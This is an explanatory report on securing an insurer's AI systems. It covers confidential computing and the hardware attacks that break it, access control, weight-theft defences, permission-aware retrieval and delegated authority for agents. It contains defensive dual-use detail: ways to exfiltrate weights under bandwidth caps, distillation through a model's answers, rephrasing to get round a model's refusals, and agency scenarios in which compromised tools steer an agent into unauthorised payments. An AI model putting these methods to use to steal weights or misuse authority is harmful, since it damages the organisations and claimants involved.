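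Anthropic's work is still research. Its design runs a small loader program in a protected virtual machine on the server that runs the model, and only the loader can decrypt prompts and weights on that server. The rest of the server's software can change often without affecting security because it handles only ciphertext. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed. In October 2026, Anthropic bought Opaque, a confidential-computing company (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). OpenAI began testing a service called Private Inference with a few business customers in November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*).

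| Service | What outsiders can check | Whom or what they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Published program files; live research machines, through Apple's bug bounty programme | Apple, which approves all the software, and the chip makers |
| Google Private AI Compute | The server's attestation; NCC Group's report | Google, which designs the AI chips and runs the servers |
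| WhatsApp Private Processing | An attestation of the server's software | That the attested server is the one receiving the data |
| Anthropic's design | No public service yet; Anthropic is exploring key servers run by other parties | The computing provider's hypervisor and buildings |

Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere already sells an encrypted version of its Model Vault and plans to publish all of the serving software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data. Providers that can't read prompts also need new ways to detect misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes one that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage.

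### When the hardware works and the service fails

Several smaller providers also sell private inference, and Miller describes breaches at two of them in November 2026. At Phala, an attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE and reached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker reached an administrative function that had no password and ran malicious code inside the TEE. NEAR AI's hardware kept the operator out and identified the software correctly, but the software was vulnerable.

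NEAR AI publishes enough for outsiders to inspect its system, and reviewers at the company teemoon had noted the missing password in August, but they missed the two other flaws that the attacker needed. Four volunteer reviews of Venice's encryption, including Miller's own, overlooked the key-replacement problem. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that these services share. Public code and accurate attestations make it possible to find such faults, but they still depend on people to do the checking, who in these cases were mostly volunteers.

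The insurer can test its setup by requesting keys that the key service should refuse to release. An engineer changes one byte of the serving program, restarts the server and requests the model's data keys. She then restores the original program and repeats the request twice, once with debugging on and once on a machine with confidential mode off. If any request succeeds, the key service is releasing keys without properly checking the TEE.

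A leak is harder to test for. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone using the secrets. The insurer could do the same with a test letter containing the login for a decoy account. An attempted login would reveal a leak somewhere, but the absence of one would be only weak evidence that nothing had leaked.

### Attacks on the hardware

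Since 2025 researchers have also broken the TEEs themselves, both Intel's and AMD's. The attacks differ most in the access they need.

Some attacks require a person to open the server and fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM, published in 2025, used a board that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. Intel (2025) acknowledged that the board gave the researchers read and write access to memory protected by SGX, an older Intel TEE.

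TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and works on servers with newer DDR5 memory. The equipment costs under 1,000 dollars (The Hacker News, 2025), but the attacker also needs a compromised operating system on the server (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). The attack can extract the keys that sign attestations, which does more damage than reading one machine's memory because anyone with such a key can pass off an unprotected machine as a genuine TEE. The stolen keys also undermine NVIDIA's confidential mode, according to SecurityWeek.

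*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented a compact board that takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's normal speed. The board makes the processor read old data as if it were new, and on Intel TDX an attacker can use it to forge attestations. The attacker again needs control of the server, according to *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026).

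These attacks exploit shortcuts in how server chips encrypt memory. GCM requires a separate nonce and tag for every write, which would take extra space and time in a large server's memory, so the chips use a simpler method. With this method, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies as a root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM. The processor also can't check whether the data it decrypts is current, which DDRop exploits. Fixing these weaknesses requires new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for it as unrealistic.

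The chip makers consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Arm gave a similar answer about Battering RAM, according to Red Hot Cyber. This is a fair reading of their documentation, but a customer who wants protection from the company that owns the data center gets less of it than the phrase "confidential computing" suggests.

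Other attacks need no physical access, only the privileges that a cloud operator has over its servers. These attacks are harder for the chip makers to dismiss, because keeping out a malicious operator is the main purpose of a TEE.

- *Mior* (2026) lets a malicious hypervisor read and change the memory of an AMD confidential virtual machine, or forge its attestation.
- *SKYFALL*, from November 2026, recovers data from AMD confidential machines through traces left in the processor's cache. AMD has given the flaw an official vulnerability number.
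- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD derives attestation keys from this secret, so a report that a machine has the latest firmware may be false.
- TDXRay, an attack on Intel TDX, reconstructs prompts from the pattern of memory locations that a program uses, although the memory stays encrypted. *OTRO* (2026) reports that the reconstructions were more than 90% similar to the originals.

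Memory access patterns are a particular problem for language models. A program that splits text into tokens looks up each fragment in a table, so the order of the lookups follows the order of the words. Patching the processor doesn't change that. Programmers would have to rewrite the lookup so that its pattern no longer depends on the text, as *OTRO* attempts to do.

### Computing without decrypting

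Two families of methods don't require trusting the hardware, because the computer doing the work never receives the data in readable form. Suppose the insurer wants an outside server to add two payments, 480 and 350 euros, without revealing either amount. The insurer adds a secret number to each, 731 to the first and 264 to the second, and keeps only the last three digits of each result. The server receives 211 and 614 and returns their sum, 825. The insurer subtracts its two secret numbers, which total 995, and gets −170. Because it kept only the last three digits earlier, it adds 1,000 to this negative result and gets 830, the correct total.

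This is a toy version of homomorphic encryption, in which a computer works on ciphertexts and produces an encrypted result. The toy can only add, and it needs a new secret for every number. Schemes suited to AI use one key for many numbers and can also multiply. They typically hide each number with a small random error, much as ML-KEM does. Every operation increases the error, multiplication most of all, so the server has to run a computationally heavy procedure to shrink the error before it corrupts the answer.

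Secure multiparty computation divides the data among several computers instead. The insurer splits 480 into 113 and 367, and 350 into 902 and 448, again keeping only three digits of each total. One company adds 113 and 902 to get 15, and another adds 367 and 448 to get 815. The insurer adds the two results and gets 830. Neither company can work out a payment from its own shares, but the two could if they pooled them. The companies can do additions without contacting each other, but they have to exchange messages for each round of multiplication.

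The insurer's model performs about 70 billion multiplications for every token it processes, along with operations such as exponentials that neither method handles directly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not yet usable for AI at this scale. The insurer could use either method for small calculations, such as comparing fraud losses with a competitor, but its agent needs a different one.

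### What the insurer should choose

TEEs are best at protecting against a curious cloud employee. An employee who copies a confidential virtual machine's memory gets ciphertext, and one who alters its software gets no keys. The software attacks show that a skilled employee with full control of the host might still succeed, so the insurer's key service should reject machines with outdated firmware and processor models with known unrepaired flaws. Given AMD's record in 2026, Intel TDX looks like the better choice for now, although TDXRay shows that it doesn't fully hide prompts from such an employee. Using a confidential virtual machine would reduce throughput by 15 to 18% at the H100 rates, and perhaps by much less after tuning.

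If thieves or the police take a server, the contents of its memory disappear when the power goes off. The disks hold only encrypted files, and the insurer can withdraw the machine's permission to use the key service. Whoever has the server could still take their time fitting an interposer, extract the machine's attestation key and use it to impersonate a genuine server. The insurer therefore needs a list of the individual processors it rents, so that its key service can refuse any that go missing. Apple's ledger serves a similar purpose, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they hold. But if a court order compels the operator to cooperate while the server is running, the insurer has to treat the operator as hostile.

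A hostile provider owns the building, controls the hypervisor and has as much time as it wants. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, so no rented TEE is adequate here. The insurer should run the model on its own hardware, in a room it controls. It can do so because it started from an open-weight model and has all 140 GB of the resulting model. A company that uses a closed model through a provider's service doesn't have that option and would have to keep its most sensitive records out of the prompts. Even in its own building, the insurer should leave confidential mode on, since its administrators might try to look at the data.

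The insurer already trusts its cloud operator as a company, but it realistically has to worry about individual employees and intruders who steal their privileges. It should rent confidential machines for both the model and the agent program, and release keys only to attested software on listed processors. If it starts to doubt the operator itself, it should move the injury letters to its own hardware first.

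## Limiting who can reach training data, model weights and retrieved documents

A confidential machine stops the cloud operator's staff from reading the letters, but it decrypts them for anyone the insurer authorises. The insurer therefore has to decide which employees, contractors and programs to authorise, for which files and for how long.

### Granting access and taking it away

The procedure is the same for people and for services (programs that sign in under their own accounts).

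1. **List the assets.** The list includes the copies that people forget, such as checkpoints, backups and search indexes. Each asset gets a named owner who approves access to it.
2. **Map who needs what.** The owner records which jobs and services need the asset, and whether they need to read, change, copy or delete it. The fine-tuning program has to read the letters but never has to change them.
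3. **Separate duties.** The clerk who adds letters to the training set doesn't approve the set, and the engineer who trains a model doesn't sign its release. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice.
4. **Grant access for a limited time.** An engineer investigating a fault asks for four hours and gives a reason. The permission expires without anyone having to remember it.
5. **Review and remove.** Every quarter the owner sees who has access and when they last used it, and deletes what nobody can justify. When someone changes jobs, the old permissions go the same day.

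If an engineer needs the letters for four hours twice a month, temporary access lets her read them only about 1% of the time, so a thief who steals her login usually won't be able to read them. The thief could request access in her name, which is why a second person should approve each request. RAND's 2024 study of weight theft recommends that nobody have persistent access to weights once a developer is defending against organised criminals. Services should also have only temporary access, and theirs is easier to overlook because no resignation or job change prompts anyone to review it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data.

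The review should also cover suppliers. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a secret that lets a program use a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they used it on models outside their assigned work. The key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access the day it found out, and nobody took weights or customer data. Limiting the key to the assigned models would have reduced the damage.

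The insurer can test the procedure by picking ten names at random from the access list for the letters and asking the owner why each person needs access. It should also check whether the accounts of the last few people who left still work.

### One claim under three kinds of rule

Suppose the insurer has 300 claims handlers who take the cases that the agent passes on. Each handler has 40 open claims, with about five letters per claim. Ines is handling a claim for a broken wrist, and Tom works in the same office. The table compares a role rule (handlers may read claims), an attribute rule (handlers may read open claims from their own region) and a relationship rule (the assigned handler may read the claim while it is open).

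| Event | Role | Attribute | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines opens the medical report | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tom opens it out of curiosity | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| The claim passes from Ines to Tom | Both can read it | Both can read it | Only Tom can read it |
| The claim closes | Both can still read it | Neither can read it | Neither can read it |
| An auditor samples 50 closed claims | Needs an auditor role | Needs an exception to the rule | Needs 50 temporary links |

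A thief with Ines's login can read all two million letters under the role rule, but only about 200 under the relationship rule. The relationship rule's protection depends on who can create the links. If handlers can assign claims to themselves, Tom can read the report with one extra click, so a team leader or an automatic queue should assign claims instead.

The insurer will need roles, relationships and attributes. Roles are enough when permission doesn't depend on the particular record, as with permission to start a training run, and RAND's newer guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, recommends them for that. Relationships suit access to individual claims. Attributes are useful for rules that apply to everyone, such as refusing any request from a device the insurer doesn't manage.

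### Keeping the weights in few hands

Model weights are easier to restrict than documents such as letters because hardly anyone needs to read them. Staff need the model's answers, which a server can provide without releasing the weights. RAND recommends that developers keep weights in a small number of centrally managed places, where researchers can't make extra copies. If someone forgets a copy on a poorly protected server, an attacker can steal the weights from there, however well the other copies are protected.

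RAND suggests three ways to let people work with weights without being able to take them. The narrowest is a fixed set of functions, such as one that accepts text and returns text. Even these need careful review, because a function that seems harmless can expose the whole model. If a function returns a single weight by its position in the file, a program can call it 70 billion times and rebuild the insurer's model.

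Researchers often need more freedom than that, so the second way lets them run any code on a server that limits how much data can leave. For models of a terabyte or more, RAND gives the example of a monthly quota of 1 GB per researcher, with at most 50 accounts. The insurer's model shrinks to 35 GB if a thief stores each weight in four bits, which often reduces quality only slightly, and 50 researchers could together copy out that much within their quotas in under a month. RAND also suggests limiting the total for all researchers to 1% of the weights per year. For the insurer that would be 350 MB, or about 1 MB a day.

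The third way is a room with no network connection, where engineers may do anything with the weights but can't take electronic devices in or out.

RAND would limit the second kind of access to 100 people, the third to 50, and the ability to copy weights to 20. Some of the experts it consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless the total falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. This disagreement needn't affect the insurer, whose AI team is small enough that it can let perhaps six engineers work with the weights and two copy them.

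No one should be able to copy the model weights without a second person's approval. For a full copy, RAND recommends several approvers, including a senior executive. Two-person approval fails if the approver accepts every request without checking it, if one engineer controls two accounts, or if an engineer can edit the program that enforces it. The insurer should have an engineer try to copy the weights on her own, then by approving her own request from a second account, then by changing the approval code without a colleague's consent. All three attempts should fail and raise an alert.

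### Limits on outbound data

A model's answers are far smaller than its weights, so a cap on outgoing traffic can delay the theft of weights without slowing service to customers. Anthropic introduced preliminary caps in May 2025. It expects them eventually to make it very difficult for attackers to finish stealing the weights before being detected, even if they have already compromised much of the company's systems.

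Copying the insurer's 140 GB file out over a link capped at 10 megabits per second takes about 31 hours, compared with 19 minutes on an uncapped gigabit link. That gives a monitor time to act, provided somebody answers the alert. A theft that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday would finish at about 1 a.m. on Sunday, so the alert may need an answer over the weekend.

A thief also doesn't have to take the file as it is.

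| What leaves | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 140 GB | 31 hours |
| The weights compressed to four bits each | 35 GB | 7.8 hours |
| One bit for each weight's difference from the public base model | 8.75 GB | 1.9 hours |
| A distilled model with 7 billion weights, at four bits each | 3.5 GB | 47 minutes |
| A small adapter | 0.4 GB | 5 minutes |

A distilled model is a small model trained to imitate a large one, and an adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model's behaviour. The third row shows a weakness of any company that starts from an open-weight model. A thief can download the base model and needs to steal only the changes made by fine-tuning, which compress well. RAND advises developers to set limits as though the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. On that assumption, the insurer has about three hours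 to stop a theft.

A thief can stay far below the cap by sending data slowly. Sending 35 GB over 30 days takes only about 108 kilobits per second, so the monitor has to track both the transfer rate and the total sent over several weeks.

The insurer can set a much lower cap. If each of the agent's 400,000 daily steps produces 2 KB of text, the model sends out 800 MB a day, an average of 74 kilobits per second. A cap of 500 kilobits per second leaves room for busy hours, and stealing the full file would take 26 days. The cap should apply at the boundary around all the machines that hold weights, so that servers inside can still load the model at full speed. Copying a backup to a second site then requires an exception with two approvals.

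RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to work with, while others said they don't work and seriously disrupt legitimate use. Whether a limit is practical depends largely on the model's size and how much output it produces. Against state attackers, RAND suggests hardware that limits all output to roughly 5% of the weights' size per year, which is 7 GB for the insurer. The insurer's agent produces 292 GB of text a year, twice the size of the weights, so the insurer could not meet this limit. Such a cap is more realistic for a developer with a model of several terabytes, at least for copies that serve few users.

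Bandwidth limits don't stop someone from copying a model through its answers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack, which requires roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a real improvement in the imitator on coding, hacking or biology tests. At 10 KB each, 10,000 transcripts would pass through a 10-megabit link in 80 seconds. Anthropic defends against this by replacing the model's visible reasoning, and most of what it writes between tool calls, with summaries or shorter paraphrases. When the company trained other models on transcripts treated this way, those models gained clearly less in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defence as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to evade it. Limiting the number of requests per account also helps, and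 the insurer can easily apply such limits to its customers, since few people file a hundred claims a week.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study sorts protections for model weights into five security levels according to the attackers they should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection for weights |
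|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical, an access log |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Narrow interfaces, two-person approval |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Confidential computing, output limits in hardware |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully isolated networks, except for production use |

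Extra strength in one area can't make up for a weakness in another, because a thief needs only one way in. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed more at each higher level. A few thought level 3 would hold against everyone, while others doubted that anything could seriously hinder a top state agency. RAND considered level 5 unattainable in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, was a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements for data centres. Two months later, RAND published five matching levels for algorithmic insights, along with 44 routes of attack.

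The insurer's most likely thieves are criminals and its own staff, which suggests level 3. That level also calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, so a firm with 3,000 employees would need 150. RAND offers the levels as a guide rather than a compliance standard, so the insurer can reasonably adopt the measures for protecting weights and accept that it won't meet the level's other requirements.

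The newer guide suits ordinary organisations better because it covers data, staff and computing as well as weights, and recommends basic controls such as least privilege and multifactor authentication. For each stage of the pipeline, RAND uses weighted lists of known threats to rank the controls by how much risk they might reduce, and describes the ranking as a starting point because an organisation's own risks may differ. The insurer can use the guide to decide which controls to adopt first and the five levels to judge which attackers would still get through.

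### What Anthropic reports about its own weights

Anthropic has applied its current standard, ASL-3, since May 2025 to models that might help people make dangerous weapons. Anthropic says the standard involves more than 100 security controls, and its February 2026 risk report describes ten of them. These include bandwidth caps, two-person approval, and a rule that only approved software may run on employees' devices. Another control rejects operations on sensitive resources from unapproved network locations, even when the credentials are valid.

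According to the same report, ASL-3 isn't meant to stop state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore doesn't cover the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND's level 3 does cover insiders, so Anthropic's description falls short of it on this point.

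Little had changed by August. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack. It also expected the problem to grow, because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes other ways to get unrestricted use of a model.

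In the spring Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. In its public roadmap, the company aims for a major hardening of internal systems by July 2027. It is sceptical there that isolated networks, which RAND requires at level 5, are feasible in the next one to two years, although it thinks powerful AI may arrive in that time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the roadmap's goals are "no hard commitments".

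Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of its risk reports, but in the public version of the August report, Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't identify the six. There are good reasons to hide weaknesses from thieves, but the list only describes what Anthropic has installed and isn't evidence of how well it works.

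In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers at AI labs sometimes still kept model weights on their laptops. A lab that allows this doesn't meet RAND's level 2.

### Searching documents on a user's behalf

Most of the information the agent uses to handle a claim comes from documents that a search program adds to its prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The program splits each document into passages, and a small model turns every passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the program turns it into a vector too and searches its index for the passages with the nearest vectors.

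This calculation ignores permissions, so a question about a broken wrist matches every broken-wrist claim in the index, including those the user has no right to see. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in companies, warns that this kind of search can expose sensitive material that ordinary applications would hide.

One way to restrict retrieval is to search every document and then discard the results the user may not read. This works badly when users may read very little. If a user may read only one document in 10,000, the best 50 matches will probably include none that she can read. If the documents she may read were spread evenly through the search results, the program would have to fetch 100,000 results to find ten of them. Telling her that twelve results were hidden would also reveal that matching documents exist.

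Filtering before the search avoids both problems. The program checks the claims system for the letters Ines may read, then compares her question with only those 200, which takes a fraction of a second. Filtering is harder for a manager who may read half a million letters, because large indexes rely on shortcuts designed for searching the whole collection. With a filter, these searches can slow down or miss good matches.

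The insurer could also build a separate index for each department. A faulty filter would then expose at most one department's records, but documents that two departments share would have to go into both indexes. One index per claim would be too many to manage. A sensible compromise is to keep injury claims in a separate index and filter its records before each search.

A shared index is also risky because the search program usually signs in with one powerful account for all users. If a programmer forgets the filter in a query, it searches everyone's letters. The index should therefore reject any query without a filter. Researchers have reconstructed much of the original text from vectors alone, so the index needs the same protection as the letters.

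### Stale permissions and guessed ones

Indexes often store a copy of each document's permissions, and the copies go out of date. If 10,000 claims close each day and the insurer updates the index every night, an average of about 5,000 closed claims are still readable at any moment. Updating more often shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. A second check against the live claims system, just before the chosen passages reach the model, works better and takes only ten quick lookups for a question that uses ten passages. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends such a check. It also recommends removing names or trade secrets that the user isn't allowed to see, because permission rules do little to control what a model writes once it has read something.

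Some researchers have tried to infer permissions from a document's text, which would spare companies from having to label old documents. The results aren't good enough for medical reports. *ARBITER* (2025) tested an AI filter that enforces roles and measured 85% accuracy on synthetic roles and a set of documents. At that rate, the insurer's filter would make 1,500 wrong decisions a day if it made one decision per claim. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of this research, cites a confidentiality filter that caught only about 74% of what it should have when users left out a project's name. It also reports that some defences became vulnerable when researchers corrupted 5 to 10% of the document labels. The insurer should take permissions from the claims system and refuse any document that has none.

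Searches that follow links between records need a permission check at every step. An agent might look up a car claim, move from there to the garage that did the repair, and then to the garage's other customers. It may have permission to read the claim but not those customers' records. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that checks authorisation at each link, and notes that protections for retrieval commonly reduce speed, usefulness or search quality to some extent.

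### Leaks through summaries

An authorised search can still lead to a leak, even when every access check works as designed. Suppose a fraud investigator asks the AI system for a summary of 50 injury claims and saves it in a shared folder. That night, the indexing program adds the summary as a new document with the folder's permissions rather than those of the original claims. The next day, a colleague with access to the folder asks the system about suspicious wrist injuries and sees details from claims he isn't allowed to open.

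*Protection Is Not One Event* argues that a record of no unauthorised retrieval does not show what happens after an authorised one. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) argue that new questions about the source and legal basis of information arise each time a system retrieves it, generates it or keeps it in memory, and that traditional governance covers only its collection.

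The safest rule is to let people read a summary only if they may read all of its sources. For a summary of 50 claims with 30 different handlers, that might leave only the investigator and a director. Somebody then has to spend time reviewing a version without names before it can circulate. The same rule should cover the replies to common questions that many systems store to save computing. A reply written for Ines mustn't go to Tom unless he may read all of its sources.

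To test retrieval, the insurer can plant a letter with an unusual phrase in one of Ines's claims. A tester signs in as Tom and asks for the letter directly, then in different words, then as part of a summary. Next, the insurer reassigns the claim and measures how long Ines can still find the letter. For each attempt, *AGL-1* would have the insurer record the query, the user's identity, the documents and versions involved, and the reason for allowing or refusing access. The tester can then tell whether the filter blocked the letter or the search missed it.

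### When the model has already learned the records

None of these filters works on what a model learned in training, because every user queries the same weights. Fine-tuning makes small changes to billions of weights, and each letter contributes to many of them, so you can't block access to a single letter as you can in a database that stores each one separately.

If the insurer trains or instructs its model to refuse questions about other people's claims, it relies on the model to enforce the rule using only the text it receives. The model can't verify who is asking, and a user may get round the refusal by rephrasing the question, inventing a story or asking for a "typical" letter. Models also memorise some of their training text word for word, especially passages that occur many times. If the insurer's model memorised one letter in a thousand, it would hold 2,000 letters, and nobody could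 easily tell which ones.

The insurer could restore a firm boundary by training a separate model for each of five departments, using only that department's letters. The server would connect each user to their department's model. This would take 700 GB of storage and at least five GPUs instead of one.

Adapters need much less storage than full models. The insurer keeps one copy of the public base model and trains a 0.4 GB adapter for each department. The server loads the matching adapter after checking the user's permissions. This protects the restricted letters only if the base model was never trained on them and the server never applies one user's adapter to another's request. An adapter is also easy to steal, which takes five minutes according to the earlier table.

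Neither method can reproduce the relationship rule. Ines and Tom belong to the same department, so they would share a model trained on both their claims. An adapter for each handler would go out of date whenever a claim moved to another handler. Separate models and adapters suit a few stable groups, such as two corporate clients whose records must never mix.

The insurer should leave restricted facts about individual claims out of training. Before fine-tuning, it can replace names, policy numbers and unusual medical details in the letters, so that the model learns how to handle claims without learning who filed them. The agent can then get those facts through retrieval, where the insurer can enforce permissions and delete a letter without retraining the model. A rare accident may still identify someone without a name, and the model may lose some accuracy. These drawbacks are worth accepting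 because the agent writes to the public, and its present model was trained on all two million letters, so any claimant who emails it might get it to reveal someone else's letter.

The insurer can measure that chance by adding 100 invented letters to the training set, some once and others ten times, each with a random twelve-digit policy number. After fine-tuning, a tester gives the model the start of each letter and asks for the number. The model is very unlikely to guess twelve digits by luck, so even one correct answer shows that it memorises letters. Getting no correct answers is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a more persistent questioner might have found a prompt that worked.

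## Giving an agent an identity and a limited share of a person's authority

The access rules described so far assume that the insurer knows who is asking for a letter or a payment. When an agent asks, the insurer has to identify both the agent and the person it is working for. Ordinary sign-in systems expect one party per request, so the quick ways of connecting an agent identify only one of the two.

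### Why borrowed accounts fail

Suppose the agent signs in as "claims-service", an account that the nightly backup and the search program already use. The account must have every permission that any of these programs needs. The backup reads everything, so the agent can read all two million letters. If a payment turns out to be fraudulent, the log shows only that claims-service made it, so it could have come from the agent, another program or an engineer who knows the password. Disabling the account to stop the agent also stops the backups.

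Ines could instead let the agent sign in as her. The only letters it can then read are her 200, but it can also do everything else she can, such as read her email and approve payments of up to 5,000 euros. The log records all of the agent's actions as hers, and the insurer can't block the agent without locking her out too.

Software companies have encouraged such shortcuts. *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality* (peteski22, 2025) collected the official settings for connecting agents to three popular services. Grafana's settings called for a service-account token, GitHub's for a personal access token and Stripe's for a secret API key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that a fixed key can't show which task it is for, who the agent is working for or when the permission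 should end.

### A procurement agent turned against its owner

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, describes a scenario in which an attacker exploits an agent's broad authority. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it checks these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and sends carefully worded requests, which lead the agent to alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

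The agent is a confused deputy. The finance system confirms that the procurement agent may approve payments, but it can't check who wanted this payment or which purchase it belongs to, because the request carries only the agent's identity. If the request also carried the name of the employee who started the purchase, the order number and a maximum amount, the system could refuse a payment that didn't match. The attacker could still trick the agent into misusing its authority, but only within one order and up to that amount.

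### From registration to revocation

The insurer should give the agent its own identity and lend it a small part of a person's authority for each task. Most of the standards for doing so predate AI agents. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying several of them, including SPIFFE and OAuth, to agents. SPIFFE gives programs identities, and OAuth lets one program act for a user in another program without the user's password.

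1. **Register the agent.** The insurer records who owns the agent, which tools it may use and whether it may create sub-agents, which are further agents that take over part of its task. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends refusing any agent or key that isn't in the registry, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are actually running.
2. **Prove which program is running.** SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE, checks facts such as the machine and the hash of the program, then issues a certificate that typically lasts about an hour. The agent has no permanent password for a thief to copy.
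3. **Exchange the person's token for a narrower one.** An access token is a short signed message that gives its holder certain permissions. (It has nothing to do with the word fragments that a model processes.) The agent sends Ines's token and its own certificate to the insurer's token service, which returns a new token with less authority. This is OAuth token exchange.
4. **Bind the token to one service and one key holder.** The new token names the only service that should accept it and contains a hash of the agent's public key. The agent signs each request with the matching private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.
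5. **Pass on less at each hop.** A sub-agent gets its own token, with fewer permissions, a lower limit and an earlier expiry.
6. **Revoke it.** When the claim closes, the token service refuses further exchanges, and the tokens it has already issued expire within minutes.

The certificate from step 2 should grant access only to the token service. Otherwise it becomes what Surapani and colleagues call a universal secret, and the insurer again has the equivalent of a shared account, except that the password expires sooner.

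Revocation works only if each service rechecks permissions at every request. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an agent that sorts customer support tickets relies on permissions it received at start-up. An attacker compromises the agent's scheduling component, uses those old permissions to reach account-management functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

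The insurer also needs to review or revoke an agent's authority when the agent changes. Surapani and colleagues list a new model, a new prompt and a removed tool among the triggers. They warn about agents that gain tools after approval. If someone approves an agent to read calendars and a colleague later connects it to email, the agent has more access than was approved, even though nobody has changed its code. The insurer should keep a retired agent's registry entry because old log entries still refer to it.

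### One payment, two hops

Ines asks the claims agent to settle claim 4417 for 480 euros. Only a separate payment agent can reach the payment service, in line with the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to use different agents for different functions. Authority therefore passes from Ines to the claims agent and then to the payment agent. The short codes in the table are the standards' names for these fields.

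| Field | Ines's token | Claims agent's token | Payment agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (sub) | Ines | Ines | Ines |
| Acting for her (act) | Nobody | Claims agent | Payment agent, then claims agent |
| Accepted by (aud) | Claims agent | Payment agent | Payment service |
| Permission | All of Ines's work | Pay claim 4417 | Pay claim 4417 to the account on file |
| Limit | 5,000 euros | 500 euros | 480 euros |
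| Lifetime (exp) | 8 hours | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Key holder (cnf) | Ines's laptop | Claims agent | Payment agent |

If a planted instruction causes the payment agent to try to send 4,800 euros, the payment service checks the amount against the token and refuses the payment. The "act" field also preserves the delegation chain, the sequence by which authority passed from Ines onward. The token-exchange standard requires the payment service to consider only Ines and the current actor when it decides, so the earlier actors are listed only for the record.

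The 500-euro limit is easily lost between the claims agent and the payment service. An ordinary OAuth permission is a label such as "payments.write", with no room for an amount. If the limit appears only in the claims agent's instructions, the payment agent receives a token with that label and can pay any sum. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests adds structured details such as amounts, but the payment service has to support them. Software that handles these tokens normally ignores fields it doesn't recognise, so a limit in an unfamiliar field can go unenforced without causing an error.

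The token service can also wrongly base the new permissions on what Ines may do instead of what the claims agent's token allows. The payment agent then gets her 5,000-euro limit. The standard leaves this choice to the service's policy and doesn't require each token to be narrower than the last.

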